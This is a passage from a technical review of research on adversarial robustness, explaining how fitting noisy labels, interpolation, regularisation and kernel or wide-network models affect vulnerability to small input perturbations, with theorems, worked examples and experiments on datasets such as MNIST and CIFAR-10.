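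Ribeiro and Schön also study a more favourable model, in which the features are noisy measurements of 20 hidden variables that determine the label. With 200 training examples, adding features steadily lowers both the standard error and the error under Euclidean attack, and both are lower than in models with fewer features than examples. The additional features average out the measurement noise. They also make the tail parts of different examples more nearly orthogonal, so a shorter weight vector can fit the labels.

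The scale of the inputs also affects robustness. Dividing every feature by √m keeps the typical length of an input constant as the number of features, m, grows. The weights must then be √m times as large to make the same predictions, so a perturbation of fixed length can change those predictions more. Under this scaling, the squared norm of the weights in the simplest model levels off as m grows, but it increases with the number of training examples. Ribeiro and Schön therefore also find that more data can make a model less robust. Their results are compatible with Hao and Zhang's because adding features at a fixed sample size affects the weight vector differently from adding examples.

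### Attacks that change every feature slightly

Researchers who study image classifiers often limit the maximum norm of a perturbation instead of its Euclidean norm, which lets an attacker change every feature by up to δ. The best attack then moves each feature by δ in the direction of its weight's sign, and shifts the prediction by δ times the sum of the absolute weights. Ribeiro and Schön show that the formula for adversarial risk stays the same, except that this sum replaces the Euclidean norm of the weights. In general, the formula uses the dual of whichever norm limits the perturbation, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

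The sum of a linear model's absolute weights can be large even if their Euclidean norm is small. In one of Ribeiro and Schön's examples, each of m features equals y/√m plus independent noise of variance 1/m, where y is the label. The best predictor gives every feature a weight of 1/√m. Its squared error is 1/m and its Euclidean norm is 1, but its absolute weights sum to √m. With 10,000 features, the squared error is 0.0001, and raising every feature by 0.01 raises the prediction by 1. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.01 shifts the prediction by at most 0.01.

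The weights in this example are the best possible ones, so no fitted noise is involved, which supports the view that vulnerability can have other causes. However, the attack is large in Euclidean length. Changing 10,000 features by 0.01 each gives a perturbation of length 1, while the typical input has length 1.4. Ribeiro and Schön warn that the most extreme results usually come from this kind of mismatch, in which the attack is limited in maximum norm but its size scales with the Euclidean length of the inputs. They find the mismatch in several influential examples, where it is often implicit.

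In their model with 20 hidden variables, the maximum-norm risk grows in proportion to the number of features if the inputs keep a constant Euclidean length. Scaling the features so that the largest one stays about the same size keeps the risk roughly constant. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion. In its experiments, which included genetic data on wheat, adding features made interpolators more robust when the norm they minimised matched the attack. Its upper bound on the added error grows with the square root of the number of features when an interpolator that minimises the Euclidean norm faces a maximum-norm attack.

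How well ridge regression protects against attacks also depends on the choice of limit on the perturbation. Suppose the features in the worked example are the head and tail directions themselves, and an attacker changes each one by 0.0003, about a tenth of a tail feature's standard deviation. This perturbation again has a Euclidean length of about 0.1, and it shifts the interpolator's prediction by about 0.78. Ridge regression with a total regularisation of 10 reduces the shift to 0.08, but the true function's value would shift by at most 0.0007. The ridge model is nearly as robust as the true function to Euclidean attacks, but more than 100 times as sensitive to this one, because its small remaining noise weights add up across 100,000 directions.

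Ribeiro and Schön find the same weakness in their simulations with inputs of constant Euclidean length. The sum of absolute weights in ridge regression keeps growing with the number of features, whatever the size of the penalty. The lasso, which penalises the absolute weights directly, prevents this growth. But with a fixed penalty and enough features, it shrinks all the weights to zero, and no attack can change the predictions because they no longer depend on the inputs.

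## Adversarial perturbations in kernel models and very wide networks

Kernel regression extends the analysis from linear models to very wide neural networks. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and the model predicts with a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the n training inputs. If K is the matrix of similarities among the training inputs, and k(x, X) lists the similarities between x and each of them, the minimum-norm interpolator is

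```
f(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y
```

The minimum-norm kernel interpolator is a linear minimum-norm interpolator in features that the kernel defines implicitly. A very wide network that starts with an output of zero and trains until it fits every label ends up close to the minimum-norm interpolator for the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Most results below concern ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For these networks, the norm that training minimises roughly measures how steep and how sharply curved the function is.

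### Spikes that leave the average error low

When the number of input features, d, stays fixed as the training set grows, overfitting with the usual kernels is not benign. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) prove that excess risk is at least a constant times the noise variance for any function that fits the labels to well below the noise level and whose norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolator's. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label stays wrong over a region about as wide as the gap to the neighbouring points. With n training points, there are about n such regions, each taking up about 1/n of the input space, so together they cover a constant share of the space however large n is.

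For overfitting to be benign, the wrong regions must be much narrower than the gaps. Haas and colleagues achieve this by adding a second kernel of small height ρ, which drops to zero almost immediately:

```
k(x, x′) = k_smooth(x, x′) + ρ k_spike(x, x′)
```

If the spikes are narrow enough, they add only ρ times the identity matrix to K. The weights are then (K_smooth + ρI)⁻¹y, the same as in kernel ridge regression with a penalty of ρ. The spikes contribute almost nothing at a fresh input, so the model makes the ridge prediction there, but at a training input the spike adds exactly the difference between the label and the ridge prediction. The height ρ has the same role as the total tail variance γ in the linear model. With a suitable ρ, this interpolator learns at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

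A similar change works in neural networks. Haas and colleagues trained networks with 20,000 hidden units using 15 noisy points on a circle. The ordinary ReLU network's test error rose as it fitted the noise. When they added a rapid sine wave to each ReLU unit, the network fitted every label with nearly optimal test error. The wave was only 0.014 high, but its slope reached 1.4, steeper than the ReLU.

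### Why a narrow spike is an easy target

In a fixed dimension, benign overfitting requires very steep slopes near the training points, and an attacker can move inputs onto those slopes. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies a kernel that adds spikes of height n^(−1/5) and width n^(−3/d) to the NTK. With 10,000 training examples spread evenly over a unit square, neighbouring points are about 0.01 apart and the spikes are about 0.000001 wide. If the label noise has variance 1, the spikes add less than 0.0000001 to the standard risk.

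Suppose an attacker can move each input by r = 0.02. A typical input has about 13 training points within reach, and the model returns the noisy training label at each one. If the true function barely changes over that distance, the attacker's best choice is the point with the largest noise, where the squared error averages about 4. Narrower spikes would further lower the standard risk but not this error, because the attacker moves the input onto the training point. With a million examples, about 1,260 points are within reach, and the average squared error rises to about 12.

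This attacker needs to know where the training points are. Even 0.001 away from a spike, the model's slope is of no use in locating it, so an attacker who followed the slope from an ordinary input would probably miss it. Adversarial risk still includes the error at the spike.

### The best achievable rate and early stopping

Hou and colleagues compare these failures with the best that any method could do. They consider true functions of smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives a function has. The lowest adversarial risk that a method can guarantee for all such functions is, up to a constant factor,

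```
r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))
```

The term in n is the usual error from learning on n noisy examples. The term in r arises because the true function changes when the input moves. If the function has at least one derivative, it changes by about r times its slope, which gives r² after squaring. A rougher function can change by about r^s. Ignoring constants, with five input features, s = 3 and 10,000 examples, the learning error is about 0.0066, and perturbations shorter than about 0.08 add less than that.

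A very wide ReLU network reaches this rate if training stops early. When s > d/2, Hou and colleagues stop at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), where time is the step size times the number of steps. This stopping time depends on the smoothness of the true function but not on r, so the same network is close to optimal against perturbations of every size.

### Training until the network fits the noise

If training continues until the network fits every label, adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(n r^d). This bound grows without limit if the number of training points within the attacker's reach does. As in the example of the unit square, the attacker can pick the largest of many noise values, and the square of the largest of k normally distributed values grows like log k. The proof assumes only that the function passes through the noisy labels. Hou and colleagues note that Peng and Yang also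 find that interpolation reduces robustness for other classes of smooth functions.

The damage occurs even without exact interpolation. Hou and colleagues prove the same bound for every training time beyond n^(6/d + 1), by which point the network is very close to the interpolator. In the example with five features and 10,000 data points, the best stopping time is about 150, and the bound applies from about 600 million. The theorems do not determine when between those times the risk starts to climb.

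For the ordinary NTK, standard risk would reveal the problem, because it also stays high when the network fits the noise. With the spiky kernel, standard risk goes to zero for smooth true functions, but adversarial risk has the same growing lower bound at all training times beyond n^(6/d + 1). Benign overfitting can therefore hide unlimited adversarial risk even when the inputs have only a few features.

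But the growth is slow, because the model's error at a training point is only as large as the noise in that label. In the linear worked example, by contrast, the attacker exploits the corrections for many examples at once, so adversarial risk grows roughly in proportion to n. The kernel result also weakens quickly as the number of features rises. With five features and r = 0.05, a typical input has no training point within distance r until there are about 600,000 examples.

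Hou and colleagues simulated training with the ordinary NTK on a sine curve in one dimension, a similar function in five dimensions, and a diabetes data set with ten patient variables. Adversarial risk fell at first and then rose. The rise was steepest in one dimension, while in the other two cases the risk levelled off at a high value. The curves had this shape even at r = 0, where adversarial risk equals standard risk, so an ordinary test would also detect the damage.

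They also tried a defence that averages predictions over randomly perturbed copies of the input, after discarding the most extreme ones. This should remove narrow spikes, and it kept the risk stable on the one-dimensional data set but worked poorly on the other two.

### Hao and Zhang's theorem for two-layer networks

Hao and Zhang study a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units, trained on inputs whose number of features, p, grows faster than the number of examples. The network is in the NTK regime, where a linear approximation around the random starting weights describes it. The true function is a network of the same linearised form, with weights within a fixed distance of the starting weights. The label noise has constant variance σ².

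Let l be the total variance of the inputs and γ the part of it in the tail. The theorem assumes that the head has few directions compared with n, that the tail is long and even, and that l²/(nγ) goes to zero. In addition, p must be much larger than both n and l, n much smaller than l^(4/3), and m much larger than p². Standard risk then goes to zero, while adversarial risk is at least a constant times

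```
α² σ² n γ / l²
```

which grows without limit for any fixed perturbation length α. If the tail holds nearly all the variance, γ is close to l, and the bound becomes α²σ²n/γ, as in the linear model.

In Hao and Zhang's example, p is n², one direction has variance 1, and the others have variances of about n^(−6/5). The lower bound on adversarial risk grows as n^(1/5), and the upper bound on standard risk shrinks as n^(−1/8). Increasing the number of examples, n, from 1,000 to a million roughly quadruples the adversarial risk bound and cuts the standard risk bound by more than half. Even with 1,000 examples, the assumptions require a million input features and far more than a trillion hidden units.

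Hou and colleagues object that the assumptions about the true function are so strict that they effectively reduce the NTK to a linear model. The close match between the two bounds fits this criticism. However, Hao and Zhang extend the theorem to a wider class of true functions. This class allows the weights to be any total distance from their starting values, as long as each individual weight stays close to its own.

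The main theorem is also limited by its scaling, under which the true function differs from the untrained network by at most about the fixed distance times √(l/p), which goes to zero. The untrained network is therefore already nearly optimal on average, and it has almost nothing left to learn except noise.

### How steep a model becomes when it memorises noise

*Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) measures robustness by a model's typical slope, the square root of its average squared slope over the inputs. The more common measure, the steepest slope anywhere, can be extremely large because of a region where inputs almost never fall.

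The theorems cover infinitely wide networks in the NTK regime and random-feature models, which are two-layer networks that train only their output weights. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 with more dimensions than there are training examples. For common activation functions such as the ReLU, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

```
typical slope ≥ (best possible test error − training error) × √n
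```

With 10,000 examples and noise of variance 1, an interpolator has a typical slope of at least about 100, so a well-chosen perturbation of length 0.01 shifts its prediction by about 1. The bound also covers ridge regression. A penalised model with a training error of 0.9 fits much less of the noise, and the lower bound on its slope is only 10. The trade-off is therefore gradual, as it is with ridge penalties in the linear worked example.

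Dohmatob's bound does not require overfitting to be benign, and overfitting in this setting usually is not, as in Ribeiro and Schön's simplest linear model. Narrow spikes can also have little effect on the typical slope. In four or more dimensions, for example, the spikes of Hou and colleagues' kernel add a vanishing amount to the average squared slope, even though adversarial risk grows.

For NTK models with a finite number of hidden units, k, Dohmatob's lower bound falls to about √(n/k), which leaves open the possibility that wide networks are robust. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, prove that some wide networks are robust. They measure sensitivity as the slope at a fresh input multiplied by the input's length. In random-feature models with common activations, fitted noise makes sensitivity grow at least as fast as n^(1/6), however many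 units the model has. But in NTK models with an even activation function, which gives the same output for z and −z, sensitivity stays bounded once the number of parameters is sufficiently above n × d. This holds even if the model fits noisy labels. It is consistent with Dohmatob's result for infinitely wide networks because the conditions of that result exclude even activations.

In Bombari and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, the sensitivity of NTK models with the common tanh activation levelled off at about ten times the value for the even activation z². A gap remained on two standard image datasets. However, an NTK model with an even activation makes the same prediction for x and −x, so it cannot learn a linear trend. The theorem also gives no guarantee about its test error, and a low slope at a new input does not rule out the prediction changing sharply nearby.

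## Whether every model that fits noisy labels must be vulnerable

The linear and kernel results concern particular kinds of model, so a better-designed model might fit the same wrong labels and still resist attack. Several theorems address this possibility by assuming only that the model interpolates. Every interpolating classifier returns the wrong class at a mislabelled training point, so an attacker who can move an input onto such a point succeeds, whatever the model does elsewhere.

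Belkin, Hsu and Mitra used this idea in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018). They proved that, with any amount of label noise, the points an interpolating classifier gets wrong become dense as the training set grows, so every input eventually has one arbitrarily close to it. The total volume of the wrong regions can still shrink to zero. Belkin later explained that this is why random perturbations miss these regions, while a targeted search finds them easily. But the theorem describes a limit and does not give the number of training examples at which a classifier becomes vulnerable.

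### Enough data to put a wrong label in every ball

Sanyal, Dokania, Kanade and Torr calculate such a number in *How benign is benign overfitting?* Suppose K balls of radius ρ together contain a share c₁ of the data, each ball contains a share of at least c₂/K, and all the inputs in any one ball belong to the same class. Each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples, n, satisfies

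```
n ≥ K/(η c₂) × ln(K/δ)
```

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ against perturbations of length 2ρ. Adversarial error here is the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified.

In the proof, each training example has probability at least ηc₂/K of landing in a given ball with a flipped label. The probability that none of the n examples does so is at most e^(−nηc₂/K), which the formula keeps below δ/K. The probability that any of the K balls lacks a mislabelled example is then at most δ. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so the attacker can move every input in a ball onto the mislabelled point there.

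Suppose 1,000 equally likely balls together contain 90 per cent of the data, and 5 per cent of labels are flipped. To be 99 per cent certain that every ball contains a wrong label, the formula requires about 256,000 training examples. Each ball then has about 230 examples, including 11 or 12 with wrong labels. Most of these examples are needed only to make sure that no ball is missed. With 60,000 examples, the average ball has 2.7 wrong labels and about 7 per cent of balls have none, so an attacker can still reach a wrong label from about 84 per cent of all inputs. The required number is inversely proportional to the noise rate, so it rises to about 1.3 million if only 1 per cent of labels are flipped.

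Ordinary test error may not reveal this vulnerability. A classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled training points themselves fits every label and has zero test error, because a fresh input almost never coincides with a training input. In the case with 256,000 examples, this classifier's adversarial error is still at least 90 per cent.

Sanyal and colleagues compare two models that represent the same inputs differently, one of which is robust because it cannot fit the noise. The inputs are numbers clustered around integers, and the class depends on certain binary digits of the nearest integer. A model that rounds each input must give every input in a cluster the same label, so with enough data it has no adversarial error for perturbations below 1/4. A model that divides the number line into intervals can give each mislabelled point its own interval. If it fits every label and there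 are enough examples, its adversarial error is at least 10 per cent for any perturbation length, however small.

### Why the theorem does not cover real images

Real data may not fall into a manageable number of balls with one class in each. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal drop the assumptions about classes and evenly filled balls. They take any bounded region that contains a share c of the data and count the balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If K balls are enough and there are at least 8K/(cη) × ln(2K/δ) examples, every interpolator has an adversarial error of at least c/4 against perturbations of length ρ.

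The factor of four comes from two steps in the proof. Paleka and Sanyal consider only the more common class in the region, which contains at least half of the data there. They then discard the balls with very little data, which together contain at most half of what remains. With 5 per cent of labels flipped and 1,000 balls covering 90 per cent of the data, this theorem requires about 2.2 million examples and guarantees an adversarial error of at least 22.5 per cent. The guarantee is weaker and requires more data, but it holds for any distribution.

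The number of balls is still a problem because it grows exponentially with the number of input features. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that if an attacker can change each pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, covering the whole space of images would require at least 10^784 training examples.

The theorem is more useful when part of the data is tightly clustered. If a single ball covers 20 per cent of the inputs, about 4,200 examples with 5 per cent flipped labels are enough to guarantee an adversarial error of 5 per cent.

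No theorem could do much better without further assumptions, because robust interpolators exist in high dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal prove this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, with an attacker who can move them by less than 1/4. Even with 1.01^d noisy training examples, some classifier fits every label and has an adversarial error close to zero. This classifier predicts correctly everywhere except at the mislabelled training points, and the attacker can almost never reach one because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about 1.4 apart. A small colour image has 3,072 values, and at d = 3,072, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion.

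A model that fits noisy labels therefore need not be vulnerable. It will be vulnerable if the training data are dense enough for an attacker to reach a mislabelled point from most inputs. When the data are sparser, its vulnerability depends on its predictions between the training points.

### Networks trained on flipped labels

Sanyal and colleagues test this on actual networks, starting with a problem called toy-MNIST. They take one image of a 0 and one of a 1, create 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise, and flip some of the labels. They then attack a four-layer network by repeatedly adjusting the input pixels to increase the network's loss, changing each pixel by at most 64/255.

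The amount of pixel noise determines whether the network can fit the wrong labels. With a variance of 0.1, the copies of each image are too similar for the network to tell the mislabelled ones apart, and both test error and adversarial error stay low. With a variance of 0.5, the network fits every label, test error rises, and adversarial error rises more. With a variance of 0.3, adversarial error rises rapidly once the network starts to fit the wrong labels, while test error remains very low.

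Two observations link these failures to the wrong labels. First, in the network's internal representation, most successful attacks lie close to mislabelled training examples of the class the network wrongly predicts. Second, far fewer attacks succeed after 20 iterations, when the network has learned only the correctly labelled examples, than after 160, when it has also fitted the mislabelled ones.

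The pattern is similar on the full MNIST collection and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers gave random labels to a varying share of the training images, then trained one network on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10 (ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19). Adversarial error rose sharply with the noise rate, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. According to Paleka and Sanyal's reading of the DenseNet121 results, an attack that changed each pixel by 0.004 caused 80 per cent error when the noise rate was 10 per cent. At a noise rate of 70 per cent, a change of 0.001 had the same effect.

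Those readings are hard to reconcile with the covering argument. If attacks succeed by reaching mislabelled points in k-dimensional data, quadrupling their reach should have the same effect as multiplying the noise rate by 4^k. Here it had the same effect as multiplying the rate by seven, which would make k about 1.4. Photographs vary in far more than 1.4 dimensions, so the networks must be vulnerable well beyond the immediate surroundings of the mislabelled points.

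Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks fit a wrong label by misclassifying a region that widens away from the data. In their example, all the inputs lie on a line in a plane, and each misclassified region is shaped like a T. The stem touches the line only at the mislabelled point, but the crossbar extends over many correctly labelled points. An attacker can push those points into the crossbar by moving them slightly off the line. As in linear models, the attack uses a direction in which the data hardly vary.

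They found such regions in a small network trained on 50 points in three dimensions with 10 per cent of the labels flipped. Moving almost any point by less than 0.04 in the direction with the least variation could change its prediction. Networks trained on the correct labels were less vulnerable to this. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that, for networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed to guarantee vulnerability grows only polynomially with the number of input features and hidden units.

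### Which wrong labels do the damage

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards, and the wrong labels were random. Random flips are close to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal compare them with flips chosen by an adversary, who can place the same expected number of wrong labels anywhere. Random flips cause at least half as much adversarial error as the adversary's flips if the perturbation can be twice as long and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

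Human labelling mistakes reduce robustness less than random label flips do. In a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by a majority vote of three people, about 9 per cent of the labels were wrong. A ResNet34 network that fitted all of these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, and more robust than one that fitted the same number of random flips. Human mistakes were also less harmful than random ones on CIFAR-100, where about 40 per cent of the human labels were wrong.

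A likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images more often. The mislabelled images in CIFAR-10 had above-average memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a model does on an example when that example is left out of training. In sparse parts of the data, few test inputs are close enough to a mislabelled example for an attacker to exploit it. Paleka and Sanyal prove this for a simple distribution in which half the data fall into A common groups and half into a much larger number, B, of rare ones. With random flips, every interpolator has a substantial adversarial error. If the same number of wrong labels occur only in the rare groups, some interpolator has an adversarial error of order A/B.

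*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that, in adversarial training, wrong labels on ordinary examples steadily reduced accuracy under attack as training went on, but wrong labels on hard examples barely affected it. Both kinds reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. The rate of label errors is therefore a poor measure of the risk without some idea of which examples are mislabeled.

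Robustly trained models also leave some wrong labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15 per cent of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted all of these labels, while an adversarially trained one got 997 training examples wrong, of which 994 were mislabelled. Randomly labelling 15 per cent of the 60,000 images would make about 8,100 labels wrong, so the adversarially trained network must still have fitted most of the noise.

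The researchers also identified images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 that were already mislabelled in the original datasets, and models trained with two robust methods fitted none of these wrong labels. The models also failed to fit correctly labelled images of unusual kinds, which reduces accuracy on similar test images. For a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with the larger of two perturbation sizes lowered training accuracy from 99.98 to 86.03 per cent and test accuracy from 95.25 to 81.62 per cent.

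Later studies suggest that robust training does not always ignore noise. Work described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* found that, with some training algorithms, networks can memorise perturbed examples with completely random labels, and that this can cause robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new data falls as training continues. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that adversarial training itself creates label noise, because a perturbed image keeps the original's label though that label may fit it less well.

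The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) disagrees, concluding that memorisation does not seem to be responsible for adversarial vulnerability. But it infers this from work that attributes the vulnerability to fragile input features, and it states that no relevant studies of memorisation exist, although the experiments on flipped labels had already appeared. Memorisation and fragile features could both contribute. Sanyal and colleagues themselves report that removing noisy labels is not enough to make a model robust.

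### The largest noise within reach

For regression, Peng and Yang calculate the lowest adversarial risk that any interpolator can guarantee. Their inputs are spread fairly evenly over the d-dimensional unit cube, where d is the number of features. They count a model as interpolating if its predictions are within a tolerance δ of every training label, so δ = 0 means an exact fit.

Without an attacker, interpolation does not worsen the best achievable rate. One can take the best non-interpolating estimator and change its value only at the training points, which has no effect on the average error over fresh inputs. (The spiky kernels of Haas and colleagues are a smoother version of this idea.) With an attacker who can move inputs by r, the best achievable risk for interpolators has the same two terms as the general rate in Hou and colleagues' work, plus a third:

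```
average over inputs x of  E[ max (|noise| − δ)² ]
```

The maximum is over the training points within distance r of x, and noise smaller than δ counts as zero. If a label contains noise of 3 and the model must come within 1 of that label, the model's error there is at least 2. The attacker chooses the training point within reach where this unavoidable error is largest. Peng and Yang prove that the modified estimator achieves this risk up to a constant factor, so a better architecture could not remove the third term.

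The table gives its approximate size for two input features, noise of variance 1 and r = 0.02, the values used earlier for the spiky kernel. The approximation ignores the edges of the square.

| Tolerance δ | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.3 |

The third term becomes negligible if δ is at least a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n). But the largest of n normally distributed noise values is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, or 4.3 for 10,000 examples. With that much tolerance, an accurate model that fits none of the noise counts as an interpolator. If δ grows more slowly than √(log n) and r is at least about n^(−1/d), the typical distance between neighbouring training points, the risk falls more slowly than any power of n. If δ is at most a fixed multiple of the noise level, the risk does not go to zero for r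 of this size. For slightly larger perturbations, it grows without limit, and a model that always predicts zero does better.

More data can make an interpolator less robust because extra examples put more noisy labels within the attacker's reach. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". For other methods, more data never worsens the best achievable rate.

Interpolation also makes models sensitive to much smaller perturbations. Suppose the true function has one derivative and the data has two input features and 10,000 examples. If we ignore constants, the best non-interpolating method keeps its standard rate against perturbations up to about 0.1, while the limit for an exact interpolator is about 0.001.

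More input features have the opposite effect, as in the kernel results, because they spread out the training points. Peng and Yang nevertheless conclude that no neural network that nearly interpolates can achieve the best possible robustness, whatever its architecture. This follows from their assumptions but matters little for images, because with 784 pixels and 60,000 examples, n^(−1/d) is 0.99, almost the full range of a pixel. Their theorem and Paleka and Sanyal's robust interpolator thus both indicate that mislabelled points alone do little harm when the attacker cannot reach them.

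### Simulations and fuel consumption data

Peng and Yang compare six methods on problems with a single input between −2 and 2 and noise of variance 0.5. The basic method is local polynomial regression, which fits a smooth curve to nearby points. Two variants change this curve only at the training points, to bring it within a given tolerance of each label. The other three methods fit every label exactly. For a cubic true function and 80 training examples, the median errors over 100 runs were:

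| Method | Tolerance | No attack | Attack of up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | none required | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial, adjusted at training points | 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Local polynomial, adjusted at training points | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer network | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

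The first three methods have the same error without an attack because their curves differ only at the training points. The singular kernel, whose weights grow without limit near each training point, fits every label and still has a low error without an attack. Under attack, its error is about five times that of ordinary local polynomial regression. The network's error is already high without an attack, so its overfitting is not benign.

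The curse of sample size also appeared with another true function and an attack of up to 0.1. Increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples raised the error of the singular-kernel method from 1.233 to 2.246, while the error of ordinary local polynomial regression fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

In a test on real data, Peng and Yang trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of cars, using 100 random splits of the data into 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the median test error rose by 14 per cent, from 0.595 to 0.681, between epochs 30 and 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). When an attacker could change each input by up to a tenth of its range, the error rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The error under attack was lowest at epoch 20 and the ordinary test error at epoch 30, so stopping when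 the ordinary error was lowest meant training for too long to minimise the error under attack.

With all seven predictors, both errors were lower and the attack did less additional damage late in training, as the theory predicts for more input features. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of noise, because Peng and Yang did not vary the label noise. Longer training can also make a network steeper for other reasons, and the late results with two inputs varied widely between splits.

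## Vulnerability when the labels contain no noise

Models trained on noise-free labels can also be vulnerable to attack, so fitting noise cannot be the only cause. How serious this vulnerability looks depends on which perturbations count as attacks and which model the interpolator is compared with.

### Attacks that leave the true answer unchanged

A classifier should change its answer if a photograph of a panda is altered until it really shows another animal. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) calls an attack consistent if it changes the model's prediction but not the true score that determines the label. Otherwise the attack is inconsistent. When the true function is linear with weights θ, consistent perturbations are those at right angles to θ.

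Hao and Zhang allow every perturbation up to a given length, including those that would change the true value. In the linear worked example, restricting the attacker to perturbations that leave the true value unchanged reduces the largest shift in the prediction by less than 1 per cent, because nearly all of the interpolator's squared norm comes from tail weights, which are orthogonal to the true weights.

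### Why a ridge penalty helps on clean data

Donhauser and colleagues consider only consistent attacks. Their inputs have d independent, normally distributed features of variance 1, and the labels exactly equal the true linear function, whose weights have norm 1. The ratio of d to the number of examples, n, stays fixed as both grow.

They split the fitted weights into a part parallel to the true weights and a part orthogonal to them. Let a be the distance between the parallel part and the true weights, and b the length of the orthogonal part. The standard risk is a² + b², so it counts both errors equally. A consistent attack of length ε can shift the prediction by εb, which gives

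```
adversarial risk = a² + b² + ε²b² + 2ε √(2/π) b √(a² + b²)
```

Both terms that the attack adds are zero when b is zero, however large a is. The attack therefore makes orthogonal errors more harmful than parallel ones.

A ridge penalty shrinks the whole weight vector, which reduces b but increases a. With four features per example, the interpolator recovers a quarter of the true weight, so a is 0.75, and b is 0.43. A penalty of 3.5 per training example raises a to 0.88 and lowers b to 0.23. Standard risk rises from 0.75 to 0.82, but adversarial risk at ε = 0.4 falls from 1.02 to 0.96.

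The theorem gives these values for other ratios, again with ε = 0.4:

| Features per example | Interpolator, no attack | Interpolator, attacked | Best ridge model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Simulations with 1,000 examples closely matched the theory. The gains are moderate, though. A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1 with or without an attack, and with ten features per example, the best penalty is so large that the ridge model also predicts zero. None of these interpolators overfits benignly, because each leaves at least half of the signal unlearned.

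### Why noiseless interpolators can still be called robust

Hao and Zhang call the noiseless interpolator robust because its weight vector is never longer than the true one. With four features per example, the interpolator's weight vector has length 0.5, so even an unrestricted attacker can shift its prediction only half as far as they can shift the true function's value. The best ridge model's weight vector has length about 0.26, which makes the model even harder to attack.

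The two papers therefore judge vulnerability differently. Hao and Zhang ask whether an attack does far more damage to the model than to the true function, while Donhauser and colleagues ask whether another model trained on the same data would do better. The definition of an attack matters less, since the ridge penalty helps under both definitions. Under unrestricted attacks of length 0.4, the interpolator has a risk of 1.07 and the same ridge model has a risk of 0.98.

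The vulnerability of a noiseless interpolator is also limited. Suppose the true weights have norm 1 and their projection onto the span of the training inputs has squared length p. The part of this projection parallel to the true weights has length p, so the orthogonal part has squared length p − p², which is at most 1/4. A consistent attack of length ε can therefore shift the prediction by at most ε/2 for any inputs.

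Fitted noise has no such limit. In the worked example, where overfitting is benign, the interpolator's risk under consistent attacks of length 0.1 is about 1.36. With clean labels it would be about 0.0004. Donhauser and colleagues have found a real harm from interpolation, but in this example it is tiny compared with the harm from fitting noise.

### Cleaned digits and linear classifiers

Donhauser and colleagues also looked for the effect in neural networks. They took the 1s and 3s from MNIST and discarded every image that any of several networks took more than 100 epochs to fit, which should remove most mislabelled or ambiguous digits. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images. Accuracy under attack was still clearly higher at the best point in training than at the end.

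This is weaker evidence than the theorem. The best epoch can never score below the last one, so only the size of the gap between them is informative, and filtering may leave some incorrect labels. Still, mislabelled digits probably don't explain the gap.

The classification study used adversarially trained logistic regression, in which the true class depends on one feature and the attacker can change every feature slightly. With eight times as many features as training examples, reducing the ridge penalty well past the point where the classifier fitted every perturbed training example substantially increased both ordinary and adversarial error.

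Adversarial training with perturbations of 0.1 per feature introduces some noise, because it pushes about 8 per cent of training inputs across the true boundary and so in effect mislabels them. This noise does not explain the overfitting, since the same overfitting occurred when the researchers allowed only consistent perturbations in training, which do not push inputs across the boundary.

They conjecture that the cause is that training without a penalty maximises the smallest margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest perturbed example. Increasing the distance for every example at once spreads weight over many irrelevant features, which an attacker can exploit. Training with a larger penalty favours a large average margin and can leave a few examples close to the boundary. In simulations, the larger penalty produced more concentrated weights, consistent with the conjecture.

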